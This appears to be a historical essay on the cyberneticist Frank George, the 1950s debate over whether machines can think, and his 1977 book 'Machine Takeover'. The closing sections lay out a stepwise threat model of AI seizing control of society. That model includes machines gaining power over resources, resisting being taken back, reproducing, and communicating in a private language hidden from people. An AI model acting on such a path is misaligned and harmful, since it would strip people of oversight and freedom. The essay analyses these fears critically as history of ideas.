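# Frank George's 1977 warning of machine takeover in a computer-controlled society

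## Who was Frank George, and what had he written about machines and society before 1977?

Frank Honywill George (1921–1997) was a British cyberneticist who headed the Institute, later Department, of Cybernetics at Brunel University in Uxbridge. He wrote for specialists and the general public. In *Machine Takeover* (1977), he warned of a growing threat to human freedom in a society controlled by computers. By then he had spent nearly thirty years promoting the science behind computers, and a reviewer of his work had complained in 1970 that he worried about them too little.

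### Cybernetics and feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, after the Greek word for the art of steering a ship. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses information about its own results to adjust what it does next.

*Automation and Cybernetics* (1968), a chapter in an American textbook on industry, uses the usual example of feedback, the household thermostat. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room cools to 18, the thermostat switches the furnace on. When the room has warmed back up to 20, the thermostat switches the furnace off. Part of the furnace's output has come back as part of its input, so nobody needs to operate the switch. A furnace on a plain timer has no such loop and would burn as much fuel on a mild day as on a freezing one.

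The same chapter then describes a person learning a skill, who is more likely to improve if he can see the results of his attempts. Moving from heating to human learning in this way is typical of cybernetics. Cyberneticists hold that living organisms, societies and the brain all regulate themselves through the feedback of information, as Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics*. If that's right, an engineer, a neurologist and an economist are all studying versions of the same thing, and what one learns may help the others. For example, a thermostat that reacts late makes a room swing between too hot and too cold, and a government that acts on old figures might do something similar to an economy.

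Asaro also says that cyberneticists wanted to find technological means of controlling such systems and to build artificial systems with similar capacities. This practical ambition matters most for George's later worries. Anyone who thinks of a society as a feedback system will be tempted to think that people can steer it better with computers, and then somebody has to decide who controls the settings.

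Replacing people with machines was part of cybernetics from early on. George traced the field's sudden rise to anti-aircraft gunnery in the Second World War, according to a passage that Quotewise's *Frank Honywill George* attributes to him without naming the book. Gunners had to predict the direction, speed and height of enemy aircraft. Human calculators were too slow and inaccurate, and electronic machines could in principle do all the range-finding without them.

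### From the RAF to Brunel

The best account of George's life is Michael Elstob's affectionate memorial article, *Frank George* (1998). Elstob joined George's department as a lecturer in 1972 and stayed a friend. According to Elstob, George served in the Royal Air Force first as a fighter pilot and then as an instructor, and finished as a flight lieutenant in the administrative job of station adjutant. After the war he went to Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge, and took first-class honours in both mathematics and moral sciences, which was Cambridge's name for philosophy and related subjects. While there he read Wiener's *Cybernetics*, then newly published. He later told Elstob how exciting it had been, and Elstob thought the book changed George's life.

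George began teaching at Bristol University in 1949, in a department that combined philosophy and psychology. While there, he was also a visiting professor at McGill, Princeton and Stanford, and he published his best-known book, *The Brain as a Computer*, in 1962. He left in 1964 to become managing director of Educational and Scientific Developments, a company that applied cybernetic ideas to training in industry and education.

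The politics of the time suited George. At the 1963 Labour Party conference, Harold Wilson praised computers for making "decisions of judgement" in a fraction of a second that all the mathematicians of Britain and America could not make in a year by ordinary methods. A British socialist article, *The Computer, Karl Marx and the Battery Hens*, calls the speech a "confidence trick" for leaving listeners to assume the benefits would reach them. Wilson became prime minister in 1964 and set up a Ministry of Technology. In 1968 its minister, Tony Benn, backed a plan for an Institute of Cybernetics.

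The idea for the institute had come from Stafford Beer, who had run a large cybernetics and operational research group at a steel company and was now directing strategy at the International Publishing Corporation. The corporation helped fund the institute, and Brunel, a very new university, housed it. George became its head, with a full-time chair. Gordon Pask, who in the 1950s had built a machine that taught keyboard skills and adapted to the learner, took a part-time chair. George therefore owed his position partly to official hopes for computers.

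George's institute taught the comparison between brains, machines and societies as ordinary course material. The outline survives as Brunel University's *Syllabus of taught course for research students* (2003), a web copy of an older document. Its unit on management begins by comparing the human nervous system with other systems, including those of business and government. Another unit covers the idea that commercial, social and industrial systems belong to the class of organisms. A seminar on philosophical issues covers whether an artefact can have purposes other than its designer's, whether it can modify its own goals, and whether people can hold it responsible for what it does. The syllabus does not answer these questions or show which teacher wrote them, but they show that machines with goals of their own were a normal subject for discussion at the institute.

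The evidence is mixed on how literally George took the comparisons. The syllabus has an entry on argument by analogy "and its dangers", and Bernard Scott, a postgraduate there, recalls in *A life in cybernetics* (2022) learning the role of models and analogies from Pask, Beer, George and others. Elstob writes that George's philosophical training made him wary of overstating how far minds and human societies are logical or computational. Elstob was a friend judging George's whole career, and the reviewers of 1970 got a rather different impression.

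The institute became a full department within a few years and taught only postgraduates. During the university cuts of the early 1980s, when departments with fewer than about fifteen academics were widely considered uneconomical, Brunel made Cybernetics a division of Electrical Engineering and Electronics. George, who was past 60, left to write and edit journals. Elstob credits him with more than fifty books.

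### The automation debate and the book of 1959

George's first book on machines and society was *Automation, Cybernetics and Society* (1959). Automation, the use of machines to do and regulate work that people did before, had dominated popular debate in Britain in the mid-1950s, as Hamilton (1997) notes in a thesis on industrial control technology, but factories were slower to adopt it. Three British electronics firms and one machine-tool maker started projects to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected market never appeared, and the firms abandoned all of these early projects. Hamilton mainly blames the conservatism of the traditional machine-tool makers.

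Publishers benefited more from automation than engineers did. One reviewer covered two popular books together, George Soule's *What Automation Does to Human Beings* and R. H. Macmillan's *Automation, Friend or Foe?* (1956). Macmillan's book is only 100 pages long, but its index has entries for mill wheels and lathes as well as for labour, purchasing power, Keynes and Marx.

Writers on the left disagreed about how much was new. *Automation: no third way*, a newspaper review of S. Lilley's *Automation and Social Progress*, argued that modern capitalism had raised production so far that poverty was no longer a law of nature and persisted only because of class relations. On this view, who owns the machines matters more than the machines themselves. The socialist article *The Automatic Factory* was more sceptical about the machines. It observed that people had been predicting unprecedented leaps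 in productivity for a century, and that nobody had yet produced evidence that automation could rapidly raise output across industry as a whole. Many workers who had left the land and the mines had ended up making machines for farms and mines.

In the 1960s the most visible British optimist was probably the industrialist Sir Leon Bagrit. A reviewer of his *The Age of Automation*, in *The Soft Machine* (1966), called him "totally committed to automation". Eleven years before *Machine Takeover*, the reviewer complained that Bagrit ignored the threat to privacy and individual freedom from a permanent "bank" of information about each citizen. This was an early version of the 1970s term "data bank", which meant a large computer store of records, often about individuals.

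It is harder to say where George stood in this debate in 1959. His book of that year ran to 283 pages and was published in both London and New York. The *American Catholic Sociological Review* published a review, *Automation, Cybernetics, and Society* (1959), and the Association for Symbolic Logic published another, *Automation cybernetics and society* (1972). The surviving listings of these reviews don't describe his argument, and the book's title doesn't show whether he expected automation to free people or put them out of work. His earliest social views that can be judged date from 1970.

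### The lectures of 1970

*Computers, Science and Society* (1970) was based on eight lectures for non-specialists. George explained what computers are and what they had achieved, and speculated about how they would affect science and society. His topics included automated education and the simulation of human organs on a computer, as a step towards building replacements. This account of his views relies mostly on two reviewers, neither of whom was persuaded.

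Philip Hinchliff reviewed the book in the *Freethinker*, a secular humanist weekly, on 19 September 1970. He thought it superficial in places but well worth reading, and he reported George's social programme fairly fully. In his account, George argued that an automated society was developing, and that people needed to apply scientific principles to it if technology was to add to human happiness rather than detract from it. George thought cybernetics could regulate social evolution and do away with the chaos of the market. In schools, he proposed, teaching machines could supplement the human teacher by breaking a subject into a sequence of questions and using feedback to make sure the pupil had absorbed each part before going on.

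Hinchliff's main complaint was that George's enthusiasm for science often blinded him to the dangers of the fully automated society, which George regarded as virtually inevitable. Hinchliff asked why planners who can computerise large parts of society and control them by stimulus and response would stop short of full-scale social engineering. The only difficulty he saw was whether people would want what the planners thought they ought to want.

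Hinchliff also accused George of a philosophical mistake. In a passage Hinchliff quotes from page 23, George wrote that people should stop looking to philosophers for guidance on practical, ethical and social questions, and instead ask what guidance science offers from past experience, "in terms of the purposes which people have". Hinchliff replied with David Hume's point that no description of how people behave can establish how they ought to behave.

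The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the end of George's sentence blunts it. He took people's purposes as given and asked science for the means. A doctor does much the same when she tells a patient who wants to live longer to stop smoking, and she doesn't need to derive an "ought" from an "is" to do it. The trouble starts when purposes conflict. One town wants a motorway and the next town wants quiet, and no amount of data on past experience settles whose purpose counts. George's formula has no answer to that, at least in the lines Hinchliff quotes, and a society that computers help to run would face the question every day. Hinchliff's closing plea not to forget democracy seems to me*—*

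though he gave it only a sentence—the stronger of his two objections.

The second reviewer, who signed only as J. M. V., was clearly discussing the same book, since both reviewers mention the chapter on organ replacement and an introduction by Stewart, the chairman of the Rationalist Press Association. J. M. V. praised the technical explanations as illuminating and readable but appears to have disliked the social chapters, calling the excursions into philosophy, economics, sociology and religion "less happy". J. M. V. complained that George equated the methods of human advancement with those of the natural sciences so rigidly that even B. F. Skinner would blush. Skinner was the American psychologist who wanted to redesign society based on experiments on behaviour.

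J. M. V. supported the charge with a line from the introduction, but Stewart wrote that line, not George. It described young people's move from the physical and biological sciences to the social sciences as an attempted escape into irrationality. Hinchliff feared a future under the social scientists that George would "mass-produce", which hardly suggests that George looked down on social science. Both reviewers thought George gave scientific method too much authority over questions that everyone should have a say in.

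### Did George change his mind?

Reviews and publishers' blurbs make George seem to have turned from optimism to pessimism about machines during the 1970s. In 1970 Hinchliff thought him blind to the dangers of automation. In 1978 Peter M. Will of IBM, reviewing *Machine Takeover* in *American Scientist*, remarked on George's "consistent and deep pessimism" and hoped that George could "regain his dream". On the web page *Books*, the publisher's blurb for *Cybernetics in Management* (1970) describes a lucid guide for managers to a science that is changing business life, while the one for *Man the Machine* (1979) raises the question of what happens if the machines fall into the wrong hands or themselves take over.

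This evidence is weaker than it looks. Publishers use blurbs to sell books, and they would sell a guide for managers differently from a book about intelligent machines. Will's remark about the dream echoes George, who often spoke of "the loss of our dreams", and doesn't show that Will knew the earlier books. Hinchliff reported what he thought George had overlooked, which is a judgement about emphasis. By his own account George had already accepted in 1970 that technology might detract from human happiness if people failed to manage it scientifically.

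There was also a good deal of continuity. George already thought in 1970 that a fully automated society was virtually inevitable, and he could have come to dread that prospect without changing any of his technical forecasts. His tone clearly darkened, and it is a reasonable guess that he had lost some confidence in the people who would manage such a society. Neither the reviews nor Elstob's memoir includes a statement from George explaining the change, which would settle the question.

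## Why did George think that machines could think?

George's fears in *Machine Takeover* depended partly on his belief, which he had defended for twenty years, that machines could become intelligent in their own right. If machines only ever followed orders, the danger would lie entirely with the people who gave the orders. He had debated this with several critics in the 1950s in *Philosophy*, the journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, and by 1977 he was claiming that the parts of intelligent systems already existed.

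### Mays against Turing

The argument began with Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game in which a hidden machine answers an interrogator's questions and tries to pass for a person. He expected computers to play it well within about fifty years.

The Manchester philosopher W. Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), replied that Turing had changed the meaning of "thinking" so much that it had little in common with the ordinary one. The *Oxford English Dictionary* contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. People have already defined machines as things without an inner life, so "machines can think" sounds absurd, and Mays admitted that this made it partly "a puzzle of our own making". He suggested that if someone built a device that behaved like a person,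 people could call it a robot and keep the ordinary meaning of "machine".

This does little to support his case, because a dictionary records what people have come across so far. The word "atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists later divided atoms.

Mays was stronger on private experience. He wrote that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache", listeners would suspect it had a gramophone record inside. He thought Turing was using a physical language, about valves and circuits, while his critic, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, was using a psychological one, about feelings and decisions. Jefferson had said that he would accept a machine as the equal of a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Mays held that nobody could translate Jefferson's language into Turing's. A patient can feel pain in a molar that the dentist finds healthy, so a report of pain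 can't mean the same as a statement about the tooth.

A defender of Turing would look for the pain in the nervous system, which the dentist doesn't examine. Mays anticipated this and answered that nobody could yet say accurately which brain states went with which feelings. Later brain research could undermine that answer. His stronger objection was that Turing used psychological language whenever it suited him. Turing wrote of machines making decisions and receiving punishments without defining these words physically, and Mays imagined someone balancing a calculating machine on his knee to punish it.

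Mays's best objection was that intelligence depends on how answers are reached. A machine could do a children's intelligence test faster than any child, but nobody would seriously call it intelligent. Similarly, a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has exercised no judgement. Mays thought that the judgement in a computer's work belonged to the people around it. He quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator. Even if a second machine wrote the program for the first, somebody would still have to program that second machine.

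Turing had also suggested giving a machine something like a child's mind and then educating it. Mays doubted that a child's mind was as empty as Turing hoped. Once programmed, the machine was not a blank slate either, since a human programmer had supplied its "innate ideas".

Mays ended by warning that when cybernetics reached the "lower grades of the Civil Service", officials would treat people as mechanical objects. He also imagined a benevolent dictatorship that saw men as little more than "inefficient digital computers". In this argument, George's opponent was the first to worry about what computers might do to freedom, a quarter of a century before *Machine Takeover*.

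### The demand for an "incalculable" response

George answered Mays in *Could Machines Be Made to Think?* (1956). He began by remarking that self-regulating mechanisms had existed since ancient times, but that the question behind them had recently become much more pressing. His notes cite the pages where Mays discussed the dictionary, the two languages and the child-machine. They also cite the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White, who had both attacked the idea of a sharp line between statements that are true by definition and those that are true as a matter of fact. Without such a line, Mays could not use a definition to protect "machines do not think" from contrary evidence. George may well have used Quine and White to make this argument, though his notes don't show whether he did.

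The Edinburgh philosopher A. D. Ritchie joined the debate in January 1957. George replied in April that Ritchie's remarks would only add to the considerable confusion about cybernetics. In July his two critics, Ritchie and Mays (1957), answered jointly in *Thinking And Machines*. They complained that George's claims were obscure and asked whether he meant that somebody had actually built a machine that gave an "incalculable" response.

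They set strict conditions for using the word. Somebody must have worked out what the machine could do, given its specification and its input on that occasion, and the actual response must not be among the results. It must also be a specific response to something specific in the conditions, not the result of chance or a breakdown. If George could produce such a case, they would reluctantly agree that some machines were cleverer than they had thought. They would also think some men sillier, "for they deliberately design machines to do they know not what".

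Computers have given many responses that nobody predicted, but such responses are very different from ones that nobody could derive even with unlimited time. For example, by July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a polynomial formula moves points around in space and stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that people could check the counterexample extremely quickly but were highly unlikely to have found it by brute force.

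This counts against Hartree's remark, at least as Mays used it, because Fable's designers could hardly have done all the thinking beforehand when the problem was still open. But the result wouldn't meet Ritchie and Mays's demand. A language model is a very large set of stored numbers. At each step the computer combines them with the text so far, works out a probability for each possible next piece of text, and usually picks one using a random number. Anyone with the same stored numbers, starting text and random numbers could, given enough time, repeat the arithmetic and get the same counterexample. It would therefore be among the calculated responses, even though nobody had calculated it beforehand.

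No machine could do better, on the usual understanding of what a machine is. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who did not share George's position, wrote in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a machine's construction and input completely fix what it does, so somebody with enough time could calculate its output. If a machine reliably gave a response missing from the calculations whenever some particular thing was in front of it, an engineer would conclude that the specification had left something out. Once she had added the missing part, the response would be calculable again.

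So Ritchie and Mays were asking for something that would stop counting as incalculable as soon as anyone understood it. People might fail the same test, because showing that a remark or decision could not have followed from a person's specification would require a complete specification, which nobody has. George didn't have to accept this demand. He could say that thinking depends on the kind of process that produces a response, and that a process may be thinking even if somebody could in principle calculate every step. Mays would have found that hard to reject outright, since he had insisted in 1952 that the method was what mattered.

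Roberts (1958), in the last contribution, *Thinking And Machines*, thought that Ritchie and George had both missed the real question, which was whether it is useful to say that machines think. Scientists often need to stretch the meanings of words, but Roberts asked whether stretching "think" helped anybody explain what the machines were doing.

Describing the machines of 1958 as thinking probably didn't help explain them, because an engineer with a circuit diagram learns little from being told that the circuit is thinking. But in his scientific work, George mostly used machines to explain behaviour in people and animals, and there the comparison could be useful.

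### The brain as a network of switches

The method came from the American researchers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Their 1943 paper, *A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity*, treated a nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off. Each cell adds up the signals reaching it, some of which count for more than others, and fires if the total reaches a set threshold. A few such cells can detect whether both of two things are present, or at least one of them, and with enough cells a network can carry out any operation of elementary logic.

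In *Logical networks and behavior*, George (1956) described his method as essentially an elaboration of these nets, meant to give a systematic mathematical account of behaviour. He applied it to an expectancy theory of behaviour, in which an animal learns which events tend to follow others. On this view, a rat that has learned its way to food has acquired an expectation about where the food is, as well as a habit of turning left.

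He developed the approach in *The Brain as a Computer* (1961, although some copies and Elstob give 1962; second edition 1973). According to the publisher's description, George set out the principles of cybernetics as they bear on behaviour, from the standpoint of experimental psychology and neurophysiology. He emphasised finite automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed number of states, whose next state depends only on their present state and input. A turnstile is a simple example with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push lets one person through and locks it again.

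George thought finite automata were especially useful for modelling behaviour when he drew them as logical nets, which are networks of simple on-off units like those of McCulloch and Pitts. The same book covers learning theory, the nervous system, perception, thinking and artificial intelligence. The combination matters because a net alone is only a piece of logic. Experiments on learning show what behaviour the net has to reproduce, and neurology limits how a brain could produce it.

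In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a working paper that George cited in 1956, the American logician Stephen Kleene (1951) established the limits of finite automata by characterising the input histories they can tell apart. Such a machine can register whether a light has flashed an odd or an even number of times, however long the flashing goes on, because this takes only two states. But it can't always tell whether there have been as many flashes as beeps, because the difference between them may grow larger than any fixed number of states can record. This limit is hardly a reason to reject the model, because people also lose count.

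### A small net that learns

A net with two units is enough to show how a machine of this kind can learn. This one is an illustration and isn't taken from George. Let A stand for a bell and B for food, M for a memory unit and R for the response, such as a dog's salivating. Each is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. At every step the net applies two rules:

- M is on at the next step if A + B + 2M is at least 2.
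- R is on at the next step if 2B + A + M is at least 2.

The net starts with M off, and then goes through five steps.

| Step | What happens | A | B | M now | A + B + 2M | 2B + A + M | M next | R next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bell alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Food alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Bell with food | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
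| 5 | Bell alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At step 1 the bell has no effect because it adds only 1 to each sum. Food produces the response without any training. At step 3 the bell and the food together switch on the memory, and the 2M in the first rule is then enough to keep it on. The memory alone doesn't trigger the response, as step 4 shows. But when the bell rings again at step 5, the bell and the memory together reach the threshold, so the net now responds to the bell.

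This is a crude model of a dog. The net learns from a single pairing and never forgets, whereas real animals usually need several pairings and gradually stop responding if the bell keeps ringing without food. More units would help with both problems. For example, one unit could count pairings before switching the memory on, and another could switch it off after the bell has rung several times in a row without food.

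The small net is also relevant to the dispute in *Philosophy*, where Mays had objected that comparing brains with computers assumes that the brain works by simple addition. He said there was good evidence that people perceive and think in wholes that are more than the sum of their parts. Each unit in the net only adds and compares. Yet the memory unit stays off for the bell alone or the food alone and switches on for the two together, so its response to the pair is not the sum of its responses to each. This is much simpler than recognising a face, but it shows that simple parts can respond to a combination as such.

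Somebody who saw only the bell could not predict the response, because the same bell gives 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5, but somebody who also knew the state of M could predict it every time. This is quick with two units. A net with 300 units has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no engineer could list in advance what it would do in each of them, although she could still follow any single run step by step. Designers can therefore end up with machines that do "they know not what" without any silliness or breaking any rule of logic.

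Mays would surely have objected to the labels. Calling M a "memory" borrows a word from the psychological language, and calling it an "expectation" of food would go further. Nothing in the two rules suggests that the net feels hungry or hears anything. A method like George's can explain how past experience changes what an animal does, but it leaves Mays's question about private experience largely unanswered.

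### Gödel's theorem

Lucas tried to find something that minds can do and machines can't. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, there is a statement that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. Lucas argued that every machine is in effect a formal system, so for any machine, a human mind can see a truth that the machine cannot prove. He concluded that the mind is not a machine.

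George replied within a year in a short note, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), that the argument had a "basic defect". A decade later, he described the fallacy in the abstract of *Mechanism, Interrogation and Incompleteness* (1972). The notation there isn't quite consistent, but he seems to have meant that people can see the truth of only some of the statements in question and face the same limit as the machine on the rest.

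This reply is reasonable, but it needs another step. A person trying to beat a system with ten million rules could follow Gödel's recipe and write down the statement that the system cannot prove. But to know that the statement is true, she would have to know that the rules never contradict each other, and she can't see that by looking at them. She therefore loses her advantage once the machine is complicated enough to be interesting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that other philosophers have since raised numerous objections to Lucas. But even if George were completely right here, he would have removed only one reason for thinking that machines can't match people, and he would still need reasons for thinking that they can.

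### Did George think that the mind was literally a computer?

Elstob remembered George as wary, which suggests that George did not equate a logical net with a brain. In Elstob's account, the early George valued mathematical and logical models for clarifying complex systems, so a logical net represented the brain roughly as a map represents a town. However, Elstob gives no example of this wariness.

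George still favoured formal methods. In the abstract of *Formalism, Language and Information Science*, published near the end of his life, George (1994) suggested that a science that included cybernetics and artificial intelligence must be capable of formalisation. This is compatible with Elstob's remark, because the requirement applies to the science, and a formal theory can describe things that are not themselves formal.

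This qualification means George can't use the quickest argument for thinking machines, that brains think and brains are just computers. But it doesn't affect his reply to Lucas, and he can still say that a machine might come to think in its own way. Mays observed in 1952 that the makers of aeroplanes took the principle of the wing from the bird without copying the rest of the bird. He meant this as a warning against imitating whole creatures, but it is just as good a reason to think that a machine could be intelligent without being much like a person.

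## What did "Machine Takeover" warn of, and how was it received?

*Machine Takeover* gives two warnings, and George's belief that machines could think supports only one of them. The other is that ordinary computers full of personal records could threaten people's freedom even if they could not think.

### The book and its preface

Pergamon Press published "Machine Takeover" in Oxford and New York in 1977. It was one of at least four books that George wrote or edited that year, and library catalogues list him as its only author. The book has 193 pages, made up of 185 pages of text, a short bibliography and two indexes. The contents list of the e-book edition shows four parts and ten chapters, and the starting pages show how long each part is.

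| Part | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| I. Information and Data Processing | 2 | 31 |
| II. Information Science: How the Story Starts | 3 | 59 |
| III. The Science of Cybernetics | 2 | 48 |
| IV. The Consequences of Modern Science | 3 | 47 |

Some of the chapters have alarming titles, such as "Where the Rot Sets In" and "Sophisticated Monsters", but the titles don't show what George argued in them. According to a short summary from Elsevier, which now sells the e-book, the book starts with automated information processing and moves on to its social implications, including "information pollution" and the use of technology to manipulate people's lives without their knowledge. Part III covers cybernetics and artificial intelligence. So about half the book concerns information processing and its social effects, and about a quarter concerns intelligent machines.

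In a preface passage quoted in library catalogues, George wrote that a new society was evolving and that people didn't know what the changes were or where they would lead. He complained that those who concentrated on physical pollution had "utterly failed to see the vastly greater dangers" of information pollution. He thought the threat came from people's greed for power and wealth combined with huge technical advances, especially in information processing. He added that technology amplifies the best features of social and economic development as well as the worst.

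The comparison with pollution fits accidental harm better than deliberate misuse. A factory that fouls a river as a by-product of making something else harms the people downstream. Similarly, a chemist's shop that keeps a customer's orders so that it can bill her may unintentionally collect evidence that she is pregnant. If the list gets out, she suffers and the shop may lose nothing. Blackmail is different because the blackmailer wants the damaging record, whereas the factory owner doesn't set out to pollute the river. George put greed at the centre of the threat, so he was probably thinking of deliberate misuse at least as much as of carelessness.

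"Vastly greater" was a bold claim in a country where the London smog of 1952 had killed thousands of people, and George didn't defend it in this passage. The best evidence for it predates computers. Dutch officials who meant no harm had designed unusually thorough paper population registers, which included people's religion, and during the Second World War these helped the German occupiers find and deport Jews.

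George's remark about amplifying the best and the worst does not by itself support his pessimism. Suppose computers double both the good and the harm in a society. If the good was 10 and the harm was 4, the net benefit rises from 6 to 12, and people should welcome the computers. George would have to show that technology amplifies harm more than good, or that some harms prevent people from putting things right afterwards. The second argument seems more promising. A town can recover from a crooked bank manager, but a government that uses its files to silence every opponent may leave nobody able to resist it.

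### Records, blackmail and manipulation

Peter Will's review in *American Scientist* gives the fullest account of George's argument. According to Will (1978), George began with the threat from large databases, which were so poorly protected that they allowed "real and potential blackmail".

Blackmail of this kind requires an organisation to collect something that a person wants to keep private, such as an old conviction or a psychiatric diagnosis. Security must be weak enough for somebody who has no business reading it to get access, and he must then tell the victim what he knows and demand payment. All of this is possible with paper files, but a dishonest clerk would need to know which cabinet in which town to look in. With a computer he could search by name, or find everybody in the country with a particular diagnosis, and copy the records without any file going missing.

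The possibility of blackmail can do harm even if nobody makes a threat. A woman who suspects that a local official has seen her file, for example, may decide not to stand for the council.

Unlike a blackmailer, who has to let his victim know that he has the record, a manipulator of the kind described in Elsevier's summary relies on people not noticing. For example, a political party that knew which households were behind with their mortgages could send a frightening leaflet about interest rates only to them. The party might have obtained the records legally, and the households would have no reason to complain.

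Better security would therefore deal with only part of the threat, because passwords and locked rooms keep out thieves and nosy clerks but don't restrain the ministry or company that owns the records. Restraining the owners would take laws about what they may collect and how they may use it. George blamed greed for power as well as wealth, so he presumably had some of these owners in mind. But Will doesn't mention him proposing such laws, and George didn't propose any in the passage from his preface.

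Will also reports that George wrote about what he called the "databank" society and the "cocktail party" society, but defines neither, and it isn't clear what George meant by the second. The first is fairly easy to understand because British campaigners had used the phrase for years. In November 1970, only two months after Hinchliff had accused George of overlooking the dangers of automation, the National Council for Civil Liberties, a pressure group, held a workshop on the "Data Bank Society". Tony Benn, who had backed George's institute as minister of technology, spoke there, so he was discussing the subject in public well before *Machine Takeover*. In *Do computers threaten liberty?*, Benn recalled a Soviet professor who had named the computer, nuclear energy and space travel as the three great scientific developments of the previous 25 years.

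### From components to totalitarianism

The second threat George described was that artificial intelligence would arrive and take over the world. Will reports that George expected this to lead to totalitarianism, and that he thought all the components of intelligent systems existed in principle and just needed to be integrated.

Some engineers would have accepted the first half of that premise. In *Intelligent Machines*, a 1977 special issue of the British journal *The Radio and Electronic Engineer*, J. R. Parks of the Department of Industry divided an artificial intelligence mechanism into three components: a sensory system, such as a television camera; a central unit that analyses the input and selects an action; and an effector, such as a mechanical arm, that carries it out. All three existed by then, and researchers had combined them in laboratory robots that could assemble a simple model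 from a stack of parts.

But the laboratory robots needed large computers and were many times slower than a person. Factory robots were much simpler. To teach one to spray paint, an instructor moved its arm through the job while the machine recorded the positions of its joints. The robot then repeated the same movements and couldn't adjust if the next part was slightly crooked. Parks called the gap between the two kinds of robot "immense".

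Most of the difficulty was therefore in integrating the components. Suppose a camera takes a good picture of a part on a conveyor belt, and the computer recognises the part correctly but needs ten minutes to do so. Each component works, but the part has gone by the time the arm moves. Parks hoped that machines might eventually do jobs such as driving and mining, but he admitted that engineers had little idea how to make them do so economically.

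Even a successful integration would leave several steps between an intelligent machine and a totalitarian society:

1. The machine would have to be good at a wide range of things, including dealing with people.
2. It would have to pursue goals that conflict with human freedom, whether they were its own or its owner's.
3. It would need power over things that people depend on, such as money, food or weapons.
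4. People would have to be unable or unwilling to take that power back.
5. The outcome would have to be totalitarian, and not merely chaotic or inconvenient.

Will doesn't describe George arguing for any of these steps, though George had room to in the 48 pages of Part III. George's earlier case for thinking machines supports only the first step. A clever machine might not want to run a country, just as many very clever people don't.

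The argument is easier to complete if the takeover begins with people. George himself thought some people were greedy for power, and they could supply the goals in step 2 and connect the machine to whatever it needed in step 3. An intelligent machine would also remove a practical obstacle to tyranny, the need for human listeners. Britain had about 56 million people in 1977, so a government that wanted to listen to one hour of each person's conversation a week would have needed 1.4 million listeners working 40-hour weeks. Some of them would have leaked the secret or refused to do the work. A machine that understood speech could replace them and file the results in the data banks that already worried George. He may not have argued this way, but it would connect his two threats without assuming that the machine has goals of its own.

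Machines don't have to be very intelligent for people to depend on them, either. Parks described how American banks had coped with the rising cost of sorting cheques by printing them with specially shaped characters that simple machines could read, rather than waiting for a machine that could read ordinary handwriting. The banks accepted that people would find these characters slightly harder to read. Parks thought that, in the long run, this was the only way for banks to keep cheque accounts cheap. If he was right, the banks could no longer easily go back, which is a small example of step 4. Machine takeover, in the broad sense of control over society passing from people to machines, could come about through many such sensible decisions.

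### *Man the Machine*

George returned to the subject in *Man the Machine*, a 1979 Paladin paperback. On the cover, the publisher distinguished machines in the wrong hands from machines that take over by themselves. The publisher also attributed to George the view that a machine-controlled society was getting closer "day by day".

Machines taking over by themselves and a dictator using them would call for different precautions. Making machines more obedient would reduce the first risk but not the second, since a dictator would probably prefer obedient machines to human police who might disobey him. Taking machines away from dictators would not stop a machine that does not follow anyone's orders.

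The cover copy also partly explains how machines would gain power, saying that people would give it to them. Machines would do all of society's chores, and people would increasingly entrust them with storing and controlling information. The publisher called these two of the most crucial areas of power. The machines would also be able to reproduce and to communicate in their own language. Reproduction would make them harder to stop, because closing human-run factories would no longer cut off the supply, and a private language would make it harder to find out what they were doing.

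This still leaves a gap at step 4. People entrust a great deal to accountants and airline pilots but can still sack them. To show that machines would be different, George would have to explain why people couldn't take the work back, perhaps because they had forgotten how to do it or because the machines would resist. The publisher didn't choose between these explanations.

### Will's review

There are few signs that *Machine Takeover* had much influence. Elstob's memorial article recalled the great impact and many translations of *The Brain as a Computer* but didn't mention the 1977 book. Libraries did buy it, and a Malaysian catalogue lists copies at an air force base in Kuantan. *American Scientist* reprinted Will's review in 2012.

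Will, who worked at IBM's main research centre, thought the book contained "strong stuff" and was well worth reading, and not only for computer scientists. George's wide reading about data banks impressed him, and he recommended the book as an introduction to the subject. He called George a keen observer whose only fault here was his pessimism. This praise deserves some weight, because IBM sold many of the computers that held data banks and its employees had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

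He was much less impressed by the chapters on artificial intelligence, where he thought George "wanders off base". Will gave no argument for this, but referred readers to recent books by Hubert Dreyfus, Joseph Weizenbaum and Margaret Boden for different views. These authors disagreed with one another. Dreyfus doubted that computers could match human intelligence, while Boden was sympathetic to the field. George could hardly have consulted Boden's book, which was still awaiting publication when The Radio and Electronic Engineer printed a note about her in the late summer of 1977. Parks's account of slow laboratory robots and inflexible industrial ones supports Will's judgement better than anything in the review.

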